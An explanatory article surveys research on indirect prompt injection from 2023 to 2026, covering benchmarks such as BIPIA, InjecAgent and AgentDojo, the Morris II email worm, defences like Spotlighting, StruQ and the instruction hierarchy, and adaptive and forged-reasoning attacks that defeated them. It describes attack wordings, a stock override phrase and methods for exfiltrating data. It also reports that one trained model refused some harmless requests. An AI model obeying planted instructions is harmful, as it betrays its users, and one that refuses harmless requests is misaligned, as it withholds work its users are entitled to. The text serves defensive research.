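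The disagreement ran both ways. Thacker's remark about existential threats and the complaint from Greshake's team about futuristic risks both treat the safety community's main concern as separate. Another comment under Hubinger's post may explain why Bing Chat did not bring the two sides together. It objects to the idea that people will take AI risk seriously after a "warning shot", a frightening but harmless accident. The comment argues that people have to interpret an event as a warning shot, and others can always call the same event a minor bug that is easy to patch.

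### LessWrong's tag

LessWrong now has a tag for posts about prompt injection, which it defines as text meant to make a language model go against its instructions, for example by confusing it about which text is instruction and which is content. This definition covers both direct and indirect prompt injection and could include many jailbreaks. The tag's description dates from an edit on 5 February 2026, so it doesn't show what the site's readers thought in 2023.

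Counting the posts under the "prompt injection" tag would not measure their interest either, because the count could miss relevant posts listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Prompt Engineering* page. Around the end of 2023, Peter Hroššo proposed a solution to prompt injection in *LLM keys*, which that page lists with posts about getting better results from prompts. In 2024 the page gained a demonstration by Milan Weibel in which politically charged language got an OpenAI model to disobey its system prompt.

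The tag covers posts that contain injections as well as posts that discuss them. According to its description, AI agents reading the site may want to block everything under the tag. LessWrong may add features to help them do so. Until then, an agent trained to ignore instructions on web pages might ignore this suggestion too, unless its developer has already read the page and built the block into the software around the model.

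## The first measurements on tool-using agents, 2023 to 2024

By the autumn of 2023, indirect prompt injection had worked on Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, but nobody had measured how often it worked. Between October 2023 and June 2024, four research groups built benchmarks, which are sets of tests that anyone can run on a model, and published the attacks' success rates. All four groups tested some version of GPT-4, and the success rates against it ranged from under 7 percent to at least 70 percent. Much of that spread is probably because the groups defined success differently and worded their attacks differently.

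### A definition that made counting possible

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, objected that earlier work on prompt injection consisted mostly of case studies. They are a different group from the one that attacked 36 applications with HouYi. Their definition of prompt injection starts from a task, which consists of an instruction and some data. In their example, a hiring manager uses an application to screen CVs. The instruction is to check whether the applicant has enough experience with a certain programming tool, and the data is the text of the CV. The application joins the instruction *s* and the data *x* end to end, written *s* ⊕ *x*, and sends the result to the model *f*, which returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*).

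The attacker, here the applicant, has a task of their own, with an instruction *s′* and data *x′*. They can't touch the manager's instruction, but they can write whatever they like in the CV. An attack is a function *A* that combines the original data with the attacker's task to make compromised data:

*x̃* = *A*(*x*, *s′*, *x′*)

The model now returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x̃*). The attack succeeds if the application "accomplishes an injected task instead of the target task", where the target task is the one the user wanted.

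A tester can measure how often an injection works by giving the injected task a known right answer and counting how often the application produces it. Liu and colleagues took seven ordinary language tasks, such as detecting spam, correcting grammar and summarising text. They combined each one as the user's task with each one as the attacker's, which made 49 combinations, and ran 100 pairs of examples for each combination on ten models.

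They measured how well the model did the attacker's task and called this the "attack success value". A model that follows an instruction to detect spam but does it badly gets a low value, so they added a "matching rate", which compares the model's answer under attack with its answer when given the same task directly. Averaged over all models and combinations, their strongest attack had an attack success value of 0.62 and a matching rate of 0.78. The gap suggests that models often followed the attacker's instruction but got the answer wrong.

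The strongest attack combined several existing tricks, including a false claim that the first task was finished. But the simplest attack, which only added the attacker's task to the data, scored 0.62 on GPT-4, compared with 0.70 for the false claim alone. These attacks worked even though the researchers had labelled the instruction and the data separately, by putting the instruction in GPT-4's system prompt and the data in the user's message.

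Nobody would have been harmed in these tests, since a hijacked model only did one language exercise instead of another. The definition is also too narrow because of the words "instead of". Read literally, it does not cover an email assistant that does both tasks, forwarding a contract to a stranger and then writing the summary its user asked for.

### BIPIA

In December 2023, Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, from two Chinese universities and Microsoft, introduced BIPIA in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*. They describe it as the first benchmark for indirect prompt injection. The figures below come from the version they revised for publication in 2025.

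In BIPIA's five tasks, a model answers questions about an email, a web page, a table or faulty computer code, or summarises a news article. An attacker has written one instruction somewhere in that material. The researchers wrote 250 such instructions, half for testing and half for training defences, and tried each at the beginning, middle and end of the text. Combining 50 emails, 75 instructions and three positions gave 11,250 prompts for the email task, and the whole test set had 86,250. The researchers used fixed rules, a language model, and software that identifies a text's language to judge whether an attack had worked.

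All 25 models followed some of the injected instructions. GPT-4 did so in 31.0 percent of cases and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 26.2 percent, compared with an average of 11.8 percent. ChatGLM-6B, a small and weak model, had the lowest rate, at 5.3 percent.

Yi and colleagues compared these rates with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers. Higher-rated models tended to be easier to attack, with a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none. Without OpenAI's two models, the correlation across the other 23 falls to about 0.4. Only 8 percent of attacks succeeded against WizardLM-70B, the highest-rated of those 23, about half the rate for the much lower-rated Llama 2 7B.

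The code task showed no such relationship. GPT-4 sometimes identified the attacker's code as malicious, especially if it would alter the user's computer, and refused to recommend it. The researchers suggest that these refusals may have cancelled out the effect of its greater tendency to follow instructions.

The order of the prompt also affected the rates. Attacks on GPT-4 succeeded 39 percent of the time when it was summarising an article, but only 15 percent when it was answering questions about an email. The user's question came after the email, but the article came at the end of the summarising prompt, so the attacker's instruction could be the last thing the model read. Injected instructions also worked better at the end of a text than at the beginning or in the middle. A developer could therefore lower the rate by moving the user's request to the end of the prompt, without improving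 the model's ability to tell instructions from data.

BIPIA tested models that had no tools. It counted an attack as successful if the model's answer contained what the attacker wanted, such as a recommendation for fake antivirus software. The researchers left out attacks that could damage someone's property or health.

### InjecAgent

Three months later, *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to agents with tools. In one case, a user asks an agent for reviews of a dentist, and one of the reviews it retrieves is an attacker's instruction to book an appointment. The attack succeeds if the agent's next action is to book it.

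The researchers took 330 tools described in an earlier benchmark and picked 17 that return text an outsider could write, such as product reviews, shared notes and emails. GPT-4 drafted one user request for each tool and 62 attacker instructions. Thirty of the instructions cause harm directly, for example by transferring money or unlocking the front door. The other 32 steal data by fetching something private and then emailing it to the attacker. Pairing every request with every instruction gave 1,054 test cases.

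About 30 percent of GPT-4's drafts left out a detail the tool needed. One instructed the agent to sell bitcoin but didn't specify for which currency. The agent would have had to stop and ask, and the test would have counted the attack as failed for a reason unrelated to security, so the researchers filled in the missing details by hand.

The researchers started each test as if the agent had already fetched the review, then looked at what it tried to do next. Because no tools actually ran, GPT-4 made up the private data in the theft cases so that the agent could go on to the second step. The researchers also repeated every case with a stock phrase before the attacker's instruction, telling the agent to disregard everything that came before.

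| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | With the stock phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, prompted | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 23.7% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 23.6% | 47.0% |
| Claude 2, prompted | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4, fine-tuned | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 3.8% | 8.4% |

The prompted agents learned how to call tools from ReAct-style instructions in their prompt, while OpenAI had trained the fine-tuned agents to do it. The prompt also told agents not to use tools in ways that could hurt the user, but the prompted GPT-4 agent still did so in almost a quarter of cases. Fine-tuning seems to have helped a great deal, though Zhan and colleagues tested only two fine-tuned agents, both from OpenAI, and could not examine their training data.

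Claude 2 was the only agent in the main results that became safer when the stock phrase was included. It flagged the request as risky more often, and the researchers guess that such a phrase can both strengthen a malicious instruction and make it easier to detect.

Agents that had fetched the private data nearly always sent it. Both fine-tuned models did so every time, and prompted GPT-4 did so in 98 percent of cases. An agent that resists an instruction to unlock a door may still treat looking up a payment method and then sending an email as routine steps.

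Success rates depended more on the user's request than on the attacker's goal. Attacks succeeded more often in free-text fields, such as the body of a tweet, than in narrow ones, such as the name of a calendar event. Zhan and colleagues think an order stands out less in free text. In their tests, though, those free-text fields contained only the attacker's order. A real attacker would surround it with a believable review, and nobody had yet measured whether that would raise or lower the success rate.

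Weak agents were also hard to score. Some produced nonsense or called the same tool repeatedly, which the researchers could not count as either obeying the attacker or resisting. They removed such outputs before calculating how often agents obeyed. In a hypothetical case, an agent that obeys the attacker in 10 of 100 tests and produces nonsense in 50 would score 20 percent instead of 10. The higher score is a fairer measure of how easily the attacker can steer the agent, but it overestimates how often the user would be harmed.

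Open Philanthropy, then one of the main funders of AI safety research, paid for part of this work. This is a small piece of evidence that the AI safety community was funding research on indirect prompt injection by March 2024.

### AgentDojo

InjecAgent could not show whether an agent that resisted an attack could still do useful work. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, designed *AgentDojo* to measure both resistance and usefulness in one test. They built four simulated workplaces with working tools, so if the agent sent an email, the simulated mailbox changed. The agent had to work out which tools to call, and some tasks took as many as 18 calls.

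| Environment | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The researchers wrote out the correct tool calls for each user task, so they knew which emails or files the agent needed to open and could put the injection in them. After the agent finished, they used ordinary code to check what had changed in the mailbox or bank account. They preferred this to using a language model as a judge because an injection that took over the agent might also take over the judge.

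They report three numbers:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is reached, whether or not the user's task is.

An example with invented numbers shows why all three are necessary. Suppose that a small benchmark has 20 user tasks and 5 attacker's goals, which makes 100 test cases. Without an attack, agent A completes 14 of the 20 user tasks and agent B completes none, because it makes a formatting mistake in every tool call. Under attack, the 100 cases turn out as follows:

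| Result (invented numbers) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user's task done | 45 | 0 |
| Both the user's task and the attacker's goal done | 20 | 0 |
| Only the attacker's goal done | 10 | 0 |
| Neither done | 25 | 100 |

Agent A has a benign utility of 14/20, or 70 percent. Its utility under attack is 45 percent, and its attack success rate is (20 + 10)/100, or 30 percent. Of the 25 points of utility it loses, 20 come from cases in which the user got what they had asked for and would probably have noticed nothing. Agent B scores zero on all three measures. It completes no tasks for its user or for an attacker, so it would look perfectly secure to someone who checked only the attack success rate.

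Several of the real agents had some of agent B's security. These are the results for ten models against the team's standard attack:

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4% | 54.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.1% | 33.2% | 26.7% |
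| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.6% | 28.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.1% | 34.2% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

Cohere's Command R+ had by far the lowest attack success rate, but it also failed at three quarters of its ordinary tasks. The table doesn't show whether it ignored the attacker's instructions or tried to follow them and failed. One way to find out is to give the agent the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests, a check that AgentDojo supports, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Claude 3 Opus is a more convincing case of resistance because it was nearly as useful as GPT-4o, and attackers succeeded against it less than a quarter as often.

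(The paper's introduction has older-looking figures, with models solving under 66 percent of the tasks and attacks on the best agents succeeding in under 25 percent of cases. They don't match its full results.)

Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92 percent of the Slack cases, probably because attackers had written much of what the tools returned there. In the travel environment, no attack got the agent to both book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. GPT-4o often did only one of the two, which counted as a failed attack even if it left the user with an unwanted hotel booking.

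Testing GPT-4o on all 629 cases cost about 35 dollars, which helps to explain why so many other researchers could use AgentDojo.

### Were better models really easier to attack?

Three of the four groups reported that attacks generally worked better on more capable models. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between a model's size and their attack success value. They assumed that GPT-4 has 1.5 trillion parameters, which must be an estimate because OpenAI has never published its size. Yi and colleagues found a similar correlation between attack success and Chatbot Arena ratings. Debenedetti and colleagues saw the same pattern in their agents and noted that the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, had turned up a similar result in 2023.

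There are two possible explanations. A better model may be more willing to follow an instruction wherever it appears, as Perez and Ribeiro had proposed in 2022. Or it may be better at completing the injected task once it has started obeying, which is how Debenedetti and colleagues explain their result. If only the second explanation were true, weak models would obey injected instructions as often as strong ones. They would seem safer only because they failed to finish the task, and would lose that advantage as they improved.

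The matching rate helps separate a model's tendency to obey the attacker from its ability to do the attacker's task, because it counts obedience even when the model's answer is wrong. It rose with model size just as much as the attack success value did, with a correlation of 0.64. So larger models probably had a stronger tendency to obey, at least in simple language tasks. Ability must have mattered more in AgentDojo, where an attacker's goal could take up to 20 steps.

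The pattern does not always hold. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o were about equally capable but differed greatly in how often they gave in. In InjecAgent, models fine-tuned for tool use gave in much less often than models from the same family without that fine-tuning. How a company trains a model can evidently matter more than how capable the model is. In a much larger test two years later, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness.

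### What a fixed attack can measure

Most of these rates came from attack texts that the researchers wrote beforehand and used in every case. Such rates are lower limits. If GPT-4o follows a general-purpose message in almost half of all cases, an attacker who tries harder should do at least as well. A fixed text is also useful for checking whether a change to a product has made it worse. But a low score on a fixed text doesn't show that a model is safe, as AgentDojo demonstrates most clearly.

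Debenedetti and colleagues' standard attack was a message that claimed to come from the user, addressed the model by name, and asked it to do one thing before returning to the original task. They compared this message on GPT-4o with three older wordings of the same attack goals. The new message succeeded in 47.7 percent of cases, compared with 5.7 percent for InjecAgent's stock phrase, 5.4 percent for the familiar command to ignore earlier instructions, and 3.7 percent for a simple to-do note. Testing GPT-4o with InjecAgent's phrase alone would have underestimated its vulnerability by a factor of about eight.

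(One table in the paper has 57.7 percent for the new message. This is probably a misprint, since the researchers write that choosing the best of the four wordings for each case raised the rate by another 10 points, and the result was 57.6 percent.)

The names used in the message also affected how often it succeeded. Without any names, it succeeded in 45.8 percent of cases. Using the right names for the user and the model added two percentage points, but calling the user by the wrong name, or calling GPT-4o "Claude", cut the rate to about 23 percent. An attacker who doesn't know whose assistant will read the page is therefore better off leaving names out.

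Once a benchmark is public, a developer can also filter out its exact wording or train a model to resist it, as Zhan and colleagues acknowledged about their stock phrase. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore designed AgentDojo so that other people could replace the attacks, and wrote that a serious test of any defence needs an adaptive attack, one designed to defeat that defence. Jia, Shao and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2023 definition, reached the same view in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025). They tested existing defences on more varied tasks and against adaptive attacks, and the defences did worse than their inventors had reported.

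The scores in this section are now historical, because the models are several generations old and newer tests have largely replaced the first benchmarks. Agent Security Bench covers a wider range of tool use, while WASP and OS-Harm test agents that operate a computer through its screen. *PIArena* (2026) is a platform for comparing defences, which was difficult with most of the earlier benchmarks. Dziemian and colleagues used hundreds of human attackers instead of fixed attack texts, and they plan to repeat the exercise with new scenarios because they expect any static set of attacks to go out of date.

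AgentDojo has lasted longest of the four. US government testers later used it to retest a model, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it on 13 newer models. But each of its test cases ends when the agent finishes a single task. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that an injection could tell an agent to wait until the user asked for something that required the tools the attack needed, and AgentDojo could not test this. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) still found no benchmark for attacks that persist from one session to the next, although Greshake's team had demonstrated such attacks on a mock assistant in February 2023.

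### The email worm

The benchmarks also tested one agent at a time, so they could not show whether an injection would spread. Greshake's team had predicted in 2023 that email assistants would pass injections to one another, but had demonstrated only one forwarding step. In March 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi showed in *Here Comes The AI Worm* that an injection could spread from one assistant to another. They named their worm Morris II, after a program that, according to Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models*, disabled a tenth of the internet in 1988.

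The worm relies on retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which an application stores documents in a database and adds the most relevant ones to the model's prompt. An email assistant can use RAG to look up old messages when it writes a new one. The attacker sends an email containing text written to make the model prioritize it, repeat it in its answer, and carry out a harmful task such as collecting personal details.

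The assistant stores this email with the others, and nothing happens until the user needs a reply on a related subject. The assistant then retrieves the attacker's email, and the model writes a reply that contains the private details and a copy of the attack. The recipient doesn't have to click on anything for the attack to spread. Nassi, quoted in Schneier on Security (2024), explains that the reply "infects new hosts" when the recipient's assistant stores it in its own database.

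The researchers tried the worm on assistants built with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, and used it to send spam and steal personal data. They also hid a self-copying prompt in an image. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a later version of the study, which used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails became public. In one configuration, about one in five messages from an infected assistant compromised a new assistant.

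A rate of one in five is enough for an outbreak if each infected assistant writes to enough new ones. An assistant that writes to ten will compromise two of them on average, and the number of infected assistants will grow as long as there are new ones to reach. If each writes to only three, the worm will usually die out. This assumes that the rate is the same in every mailbox. In a real company, it would depend on what people write about, because the attacker's email has no effect until a search retrieves it.

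The models were commercial, the later study used real office emails, and RAG was already a common way to build assistants. But the researchers had written the email application themselves, and IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* points out that they did not test the worm on any public assistant. Their application also had the features the worm needed to spread: it automatically stored strangers' messages, retrieved them later, and put the model's answers into outgoing emails. A product that kept strangers' messages out of its database would stop the worm at the first step, and one that showed users each draft before sending it would at least give them a chance to spot a strange paragraph.

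The experiment confirmed the prediction that an injection could spread from one assistant to another, but it did not show that this could happen in any product then on sale. Nobody had seen such a worm outside a laboratory. Later demonstrations used channels other than email. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, which spreads between AI coding assistants through the repositories where programmers share code.

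## Defences and the attacks that defeated them, 2023 to 2026

In 2024 researchers began to publish defences against prompt injection along with measurements of how well they worked. Most changed the model, or the text it read, to stop it from following instructions from third parties, and the reported attack success rates were often close to zero. In 2025 other researchers tried harder to break the same defences and usually succeeded. A few people had assumed from the start that a model would sometimes follow such instructions, and had designed software to limit what could happen when it did.

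### Marking the untrusted text

In 2022 Goodside had tried warning GPT-3 about instructions hidden in its input, and it obeyed them anyway. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, found that such warnings also did almost nothing for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, therefore had the application alter the untrusted text as well, and explain the alteration in the system prompt. They described three ways to do this:

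- Delimiting puts a symbol at the beginning and end of the untrusted text, and the system prompt tells the model to obey nothing in between.
- Datamarking replaces every space with a symbol, so that "see you on Friday" becomes "see^you^on^Friday".
- Encoding converts the whole text to Base64, which the model has to decode as it works.

They tested these on 1,000 documents that each contained an order to abandon the task and answer with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, between 50 and 60 percent of the attacks succeeded. Delimiting halved the rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1 percent, and encoding cut it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents, the rates were 8 percent with datamarking and 1.8 percent with encoding.

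Datamarking did not hurt performance on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo noticeably worse at its tasks, but GPT-4 could mostly handle encoded text, so the researchers recommended encoding only for the most capable models.

The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it completely replaced the user's task, so an assistant that wrote the requested summary and also followed the injected instruction would have passed. The injected instruction was also simple, and nobody had adapted it to the defence.

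Hines and colleagues considered what an attacker who learned the system prompt might do. Delimiting would fail, because the attacker could type the closing symbol and continue outside the marked area. Simple datamarking would miss an injection written without spaces. They suggested choosing a new random marker for every request. A marker of *k* characters from a set of *N* has *N^k* possible values, so five characters from a set of 20 give 3.2 million. This makes the marker hard to forge, but an attacker can still try to write something the model will obey without forging it.

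The researchers said they did not clearly understand why the method helped. Google later tested a version that inserted a marker after every eight characters of an email. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this version worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected instruction. If so, the markers help more by disrupting the attack than by showing the model who wrote the text. The paper also says this version would probably do badly against attacks in some languages.

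### Training the model to ignore it

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) returned to the idea of the parameterised query, which Willison had wanted for GPT-3. A developer using StruQ supplies the instruction and the data separately. Ordinary code then joins them, using reserved tokens to mark where each begins, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data. The model still reads one sequence, but an attacker can't forge the boundary by typing the reserved tokens.

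The model also has to learn what the boundary means. The researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, took two small models that could only continue text and trained them to follow instructions. They left half of the training examples unchanged. In most of the others, they put a second instruction into the data, sometimes after a fake answer to the first. The correct output always answered only the first instruction.

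They then tried to make the models print a particular word, by planting an order to do so in the data of 208 tasks:

| Attack | Llama 7B | Llama 7B with StruQ | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Fake answer, then a new order | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Both, with extra blank space | 71% | 0% | 83% | 2% |
| Tree of Attacks | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
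| GCG | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

A person could write each attack in the first three rows once and use it on every task. In the last two, a program searches for new wording each time. Tree of Attacks uses a language model to write and revise the injection, while GCG uses the target model's internal calculations and usually finds a string of gibberish. Of the Tree of Attacks injections aimed at StruQ, 68 percent were close in meaning to the user's task. The injections used to train StruQ were unrelated to the task, which may be why the defence didn't generalise.

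StruQ had little effect on the models' usefulness. When GPT-4 compared their answers with an older model's, it preferred Llama's 67.6 percent of the time with StruQ and 67.2 percent without it. StruQ lowered Mistral's figure from 80.0 to 78.7 percent. Chen and colleagues also mention Jatmo, an earlier defence that let through under 1 percent of attacks but requires developers to train a separate model for each task.

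Some of the same researchers soon found a weakness in StruQ's training. For an input *x* that contains an injection, it minimises

−log *p*(*y*ᵥᵥ | *x*),

where *y*ᵥᵥ is the answer to the legitimate instruction. This makes the right answer more probable. In a program that sorts pictures into two classes, making the right label more probable makes the wrong one less so. A language model can write a vast number of different answers, and the attacker's may stay fairly probable even as the right one gains.

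Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, trained the model on pairs of answers, one to the legitimate instruction and one to the injected instruction, and taught it to prefer the first. Companies use the same technique, preference optimisation, to make chatbots give answers people like. SecAlign needed no human ratings, because the answer to the injected instruction is always the wrong one. On Llama 3 8B, hand-written attacks never succeeded and the strongest attack tested succeeded 8 percent of the time, whereas comparable attacks had beaten earlier defences more than 40 percent of the time.

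SecAlign resisted several types of attack that were missing from its training data, and Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that it would hold up against attacks nobody had invented yet. This is reasonable evidence, but all of the attacks tested were existing methods. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) likewise reports that SecAlign stops almost everything GCG produces, but it also reports breaking fine-tuned defences with attacks that exploit the model's architecture.

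### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

StruQ divides text into instructions and data, but a chatbot's developer and user may also want different things. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed ranking the developer's system message first, then the user's messages, then the model's earlier output, and finally tool results, such as web pages.

The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. If a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars and a user asks it to speak Spanish, the chatbot should comply. If the user tells it to sell a car for one dollar, it should ignore that instruction, or refuse if it cannot continue. A model that never followed lower-ranked instructions would be secure against many attacks but would be a poor assistant.

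The researchers, all at OpenAI, made two kinds of training examples. For compatible instructions, they took a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish", split it into parts, and placed the parts at different levels. The model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

For indirect prompt injection, they trained a second model to plant instructions in search results and rewarded it for confusing the first. They then trained the first model to give its original answer despite the planted instructions. They limited this training to web browsing so that they could test whether the resistance carried over to injections through other tools.

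They applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with a version that had the same training without the hierarchy. Robustness improved on every main test, by up to 63 percent against attempts to extract the system message. It also improved by up to 34 percent against types of attack missing from the training, including jailbreaks and injections through other tools. Training the model on the ranking worked much better than writing the ranking into the system message.

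The trained model also refused some harmless requests, especially questions about its system message and prompts that resembled jailbreaks. The tests of injection through other tools used new attacks from the same attacking model that had supplied the training data, so they are weak evidence of how well the trained model would resist attacks by a person with different ideas.

A more basic difficulty is that some instructions on web pages are legitimate, such as a link telling the reader to click for a basketball score. Wallace and colleagues accept this in their description of ideal behaviour, but in training they treated every instruction in a tool result as an attack. That simplification is sensible for a chatbot that looks up scores, but it suits a coding agent less well, since its user may want it to follow the installation steps in a file somebody else wrote. The researchers left such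 cases to later work, and expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

OpenAI used the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini, and ranking the sources of text became normal practice. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that ordinary training data reinforces the ranking even without special examples, because in recorded conversations the assistant nearly always obeys the system prompt. A drawback, according to the paper, is that this training makes the model more likely to obey a stranger's text if the surrounding software mistakenly gives it a privileged label.

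Published methods were still fairly coarse two years later. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found none that trained more than three or four levels, or that treated some violations as worse than others, and proposed a method with five levels.

### Attacks designed for the defence

For most of these results, the inventors of the defence had chosen the attacks. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (March 2025), Zhan, Fang and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. They tested eight defences on 100 cases from InjecAgent, which Zhan had helped to build. Some defences detected suspicious text, some rephrased it or put markers around it, and one trained the model on examples of failed attacks.

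The ordinary attacks succeeded 56 percent of the time against an undefended agent built on Vicuna 7B, a small open model. Training reduced this to 12 percent. Once the researchers adapted the attacks, the rate was above 50 percent for every defence they tried. The same happened with an agent built on Llama 3 8B, although only 9 percent of ordinary attacks had worked on it without a defence. A detector that had caught 61 percent of the ordinary attacks caught 1 percent of the adapted ones on the first agent and 10 percent on the second.

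Both models were small, and the attacker could inspect their internals, which outsiders can't do with most commercial products. A company could fairly have replied that its own model was larger and that attackers couldn't inspect it.

That reply became harder to make in October 2025, when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some of the defences were meant for jailbreaks and others for prompt injection. The 12 included StruQ and an improved version of SecAlign. Attack success rates had been near zero in the original evaluations of most of the defences, but the new attacks achieved rates above 90 percent against most of them.

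AgentDojo's ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting, but an automated search for better wording raised the rate above 95 percent. The result was the same for a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. One successful injection presented the attacker's task as a step the model had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the request doesn't help against this injection, because the model treats the attacker's task as part of carrying out the request.

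The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on the repeated request. People could therefore defeat both defences without the automated search, though these counts don't give a success rate.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power, and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. In practice, someone who sends a poisoned email may get only a few attempts and may never learn what the assistant did with it. Spotlighting is easy to add and evidently still stops attackers who copy an old injection from the internet. Nasr and colleagues respond that security engineers normally assume a capable attacker who knows the design, and that a defence is not really secure if an attacker can break it with a day's work on a cluster of processors.

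The researchers had seen the same thing happen with image classifiers. For about a decade, people had published defences against pictures altered to fool the classifiers, and others had broken those defences with variants of known attacks. The researchers thought that tests of language model defences were even weaker than tests of image classifier defences had been ten years earlier, because many used only a fixed list of old prompts.

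The paper also carried weight because some of its authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the companies with the most to gain from a model that resists injection by itself.

### Text that sounds like the user

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell's 2026 paper on role confusion offers an explanation for why a defence that scores almost perfectly on known attacks fails on new ones. A model might resist an injected command because it recognises that the text came from a web page, or because the command looks like attacks it saw in training. In the second case, the model will score well on a benchmark and then fail when somebody finds a new phrasing.

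To tell these apart, Ye and colleagues designed an attack that should work only if a model loses track of who is speaking. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and then act on it. The researchers put fake reasoning in this style into the user's message or a web page. They tested six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5.

The first test used 313 harmful requests typed by a user. Ordinary jailbreaks worked on these models at most 4 percent of the time. With forged reasoning, the rate was above 80 percent for o4-mini and both gpt-oss models, and between 17 and 52 percent for the GPT-5 models. In the second test, an agent summarised a web page containing an instruction to upload a file of secrets. The instruction alone usually failed, but adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56 and 70 percent on every model.

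The forged reasoning worked about as often when it was absurd as when it was plausible, 60 percent of the time compared with 63 percent. One absurd argument was that the model should help make a drug because the user was wearing a green shirt. The models would presumably have detected the absurdity if they had identified the reasoning as someone else's.

Rewording the forgeries to remove the style of the model's reasoning, while keeping their argument, cut average success from 61 to 10 percent. The researchers' probe rated the original forgeries 79 percent likely to be the model's own reasoning, compared with 68 percent for the real reasoning. After the rewording, it rated them 29 percent likely.

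This is strong evidence that style causes the failure, but it comes from the harmful requests, which are jailbreaks. The rewording test doesn't transfer easily to a planted command, because users have no single style to remove. For indirect prompt injection, the researchers put a fixed command in 212 templates with different surrounding text and measured how strongly the agent registered the command as the user's. Templates stating that what followed came from the user made up 24 percent of the total but all of the top 5 percent on this measure. The measure also predicted whether the agent would obey, though the surrounding words could have persuaded it in other ways.

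The researchers used the probes on four open models: the two from OpenAI, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. In all four, the probes gave text written in a user's style a 76 to 88 percent probability of being the user's, even when it carried a tool label. It is unknown whether larger commercial models work the same way internally, though the forged reasoning did work against GPT-5.

*When Context Gets Root* argues that training does teach models to trust tool output less. Both papers can explain why ordinary injections fail. The forged-reasoning result fits Ye and colleagues' explanation better, because the command and its label were the same in both versions of the web page, and changing the surrounding text was enough to make the agent obey.

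Their account may also explain why Spotlighting helped at all, since text with a symbol between every two words no longer sounds like a user. They suggest using the probes to check whether a defence changes how a model perceives roles or only teaches it to recognise more attacks.

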